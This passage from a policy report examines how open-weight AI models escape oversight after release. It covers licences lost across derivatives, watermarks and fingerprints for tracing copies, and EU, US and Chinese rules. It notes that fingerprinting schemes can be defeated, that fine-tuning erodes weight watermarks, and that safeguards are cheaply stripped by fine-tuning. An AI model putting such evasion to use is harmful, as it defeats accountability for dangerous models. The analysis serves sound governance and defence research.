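Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. They counted a model as auditable even if its licence was permissive or contradicted an earlier one, as long as the evidence was public.

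| Steps from the original | Still shows a restriction, by the formula | Auditable, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35% to 12% | Above 50% at some steps |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

The "governance horizon", defined as the depth at which the auditable share falls below 20%, is seven steps. That figure understates how early the problem begins, because 62% of models were already impossible to audit after one step. Most people also use models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models modified two or more times. Better records at the first step would therefore help more people than a longer horizon.

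Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues traced strict licences through Python packages and scored how restrictive the later licences were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then mostly levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, while a fine-tuned model has no such list unless its maker writes one.

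The researchers simulated three rules that a hosting site could adopt. Two of them filled in missing licences from a model's ancestors. Neither moved the horizon when the site enforced it on fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many had no ancestor with a clear licence. The third rule required every model to declare a licence and treated a model as restricted if it could not inherit one from an ancestor. This moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, though the 75% figure varied widely between simulations. The third rule looks better partly because it labels every model it covers, and some of those labels would be wrong.

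The study covers one site at one moment, and it tracks visible evidence of restrictions rather than their legal force, so a restriction may still bind someone who cannot see it. The results fit those of Jewitt and colleagues, who traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used the coding model StarCoder, 314 had dropped its licence terms. Their sample includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so the figures could differ for the rest.

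A validator should not count a licence as a safeguard against criminals, who can ignore it. But the licence gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a copy, and it can influence companies that want to stay within the law.

### Tracing a copy to its source

If the label is missing, investigators can look for a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a piece of text that shows which model generated it. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour that shows whether it derives from another model.

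In a common type of watermark, a secret key marks some of the possible next tokens as "green", and the software favours them when it chooses each token. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Suppose the key marks a quarter of the vocabulary. A 200-token text without a watermark would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

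If the text contains 80 green tokens, the count is 4.9 standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a 20-token text with the same 40% share, the count would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so short messages are hard to trace.

On a hosted service, the developer can watermark text by controlling how the software chooses tokens. People who download a model can change that software, so the developer has to train the watermark into the weights. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested such watermarks against four common modifications: storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, merging models and fine-tuning. Most of the watermarks survived some of these changes, but none was reliable against all of them.

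Merging is a particular problem because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) made watermarks more durable by simulating a merge at every training step. They temporarily blended the marked model with an unmarked one, then adjusted the marked model so that the blend would still carry the watermark. With one merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average.

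Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. This was ordinary fine-tuning by people who weren't trying to remove the watermark. The researchers also set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, so a site that checked a million posts written by people would wrongly flag 10,000.

Another limitation of watermarks is that, after a reclassification, a developer cannot add one to copies that people already have. Some fingerprints avoid this problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They pick a random pair of tokens and search for a prompt that makes the original model slightly more likely to start its reply with one than with the other. A derivative will usually favor the same token, while an unrelated model may well favor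 the other.

Repeating this with many prompts gives stronger evidence. If an unrelated model's preferences were random, like coin tosses, it would match on at least 40 of 50 prompts about once in 80,000 tries. Real models agree more often than coin tosses would, so the researchers set their cutoff using models they knew to be unrelated. They tested five original models and 693 derivatives, and identified most of the derivatives with almost no false matches. The derivatives they missed had often lost much of their general ability.

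Fingerprints have already exposed at least one copied model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it in 2024 after public scrutiny showed it was an uncredited derivative of another model. But the paper also shows that someone running a copied model could defeat most or all of the checks in ten other fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) adds that extensive further training can weaken fingerprints that rely on the weights.

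These tools can help a hosting site find copies of a reclassified model that people have published under other names. They can't find a copy on a private computer, because the investigator must at least be able to send prompts to the model.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers who put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Open-source developers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that the Act requires for regulators and for companies that build on a model. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

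The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, even if the weights are public.

The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, requires them to define risk tiers but lets them decide what the tiers contain. In METR's unofficial template, for example, a model reaches a chemical and biological weapons tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4 or other models whose developers took similar precautions. The developer promises not to publish the weights of any model at that tier. A European developer could write a weaker rule, so a validator should read the developer's own framework as well as the Code.

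The duty to protect unreleased weights doesn't cover models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, since nobody needs to steal them. But if that open model is later reclassified, and hosting sites and cloud providers manage to restrict it, a slightly weaker model on a developer's servers becomes worth stealing. The developer should review its security whenever the open model it relies on for the exemption is withdrawn or restricted.

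Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a simple test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing refusals comes nowhere near this. Suppose the original model has 300 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone fine-tunes it on a million tokens:

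6 × (3 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (10⁶ tokens) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold would be 10²⁵, more than five million times as much. The test would cover companies that retrain a model extensively, but almost never a person who removes the safeguards and publishes the result.

The Commission does not approve models in advance, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine providers that refuse. A recall of an open-weight model can remove at most the official copies and perhaps some of the copies on hosting sites.

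### United States

State laws rely mainly on public disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires this of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules that take effect in January 2027, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets the state block a release. The revenue and computing thresholds also exclude many smaller developers of open-weight models, and anyone who modifies a model cheaply.

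Congress is considering a much stronger measure, a bill introduced in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That could work for a hosted model, but no government can switch off every downloaded copy.

Federal proposals have also moved away from overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, would have overridden state rules on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft from September included a similar override along with the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills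 yet*.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. When its sponsors introduced it in July, it required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
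- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had released an outline (2026) in November.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

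Of the three, the MONITOR Act would affect open weights most directly, because it applies before anyone can download the model. But an American regulator could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. It could only press American hosting sites and cloud providers to restrict them, and those restrictions would have the gaps described above.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, is guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the committee wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses and make clear who is responsible for security. The committee recognises that the original developer can't do everything after a release, but guidance alone cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

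Draft export controls from October 2026 could have more force. They cover 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The government could therefore gain some control before a release but none afterwards, even if someone later found that the model was dangerous. Preventing misuse is one of the stated aims, but the licensing process might not include a safety evaluation.

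| Rule | Who has duties | When it applies | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for systemic risk | Developers on the EU market, and people who modify a model heavily | Before and after | The Commission can demand withdrawal but does not approve releases |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Before and after | Only the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The largest frontier developers | Before and after | Only the developer |
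| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Mainly before | A federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Before | A federal regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Before and after | A federal regulator |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Nobody, since it is guidance | Before and after | Only the developer |
| China's draft export controls | Exporters of listed technologies | Before | The government, by refusing a licence |

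None of the rules in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get a regulator's safety approval before publishing weights. After publication, most of the duties stay with the original developer, who has the least control over the copies.

### Regulate release, regulate use or invest in defence

Özcan and colleagues want common standards for release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They point out that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. Each company decided for itself what was safe. They suggest that developers might in future limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes.

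*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against concentrating on release, because restricting downloads addresses only part of the problem when people have also used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from hosted models. It proposes combining controls on computing power, limits on use, international standards and legal liability. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and a company can still delete a modified model it hosts.

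Rules on use work well for businesses that have something to lose. A hospital or bank will usually comply if the law forbids it to run a dangerous model. Such rules do much less against someone planning a biological attack, who is already prepared to commit a far worse crime. Liability is also limited, because a court has to identify who is responsible, and the law has not settled that question for models modified by someone other than the developer.

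In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes an American ban on open-weight models, arguing that it would leave the field to Chinese developers. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that publish models meeting set performance and safety standards. Hedlin also wants the United States to share its methods for building safer models with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

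This could improve the models that most people use, and it would give both countries a reason to agree on standards. It would do less to stop deliberate misuse, because an attacker can still download a dangerous model no matter how many safe ones are available. But a ban in one country has the same weakness, and it would also deprive defenders and researchers there of useful models.

Investing in defence avoids the problem of finding and controlling copies of the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear plants, stricter screening of DNA orders, and closer cooperation between AI safety institutes and bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The case for controlling release is strongest in biology, because biological defences take longest to build and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

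In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it advised the government to prepare to monitor them and act as they became more capable. The government has since begun some of this monitoring, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 within three weeks of its release. But Congress has not passed a law saying what should happen when such an assessment finds that a published model is too dangerous.
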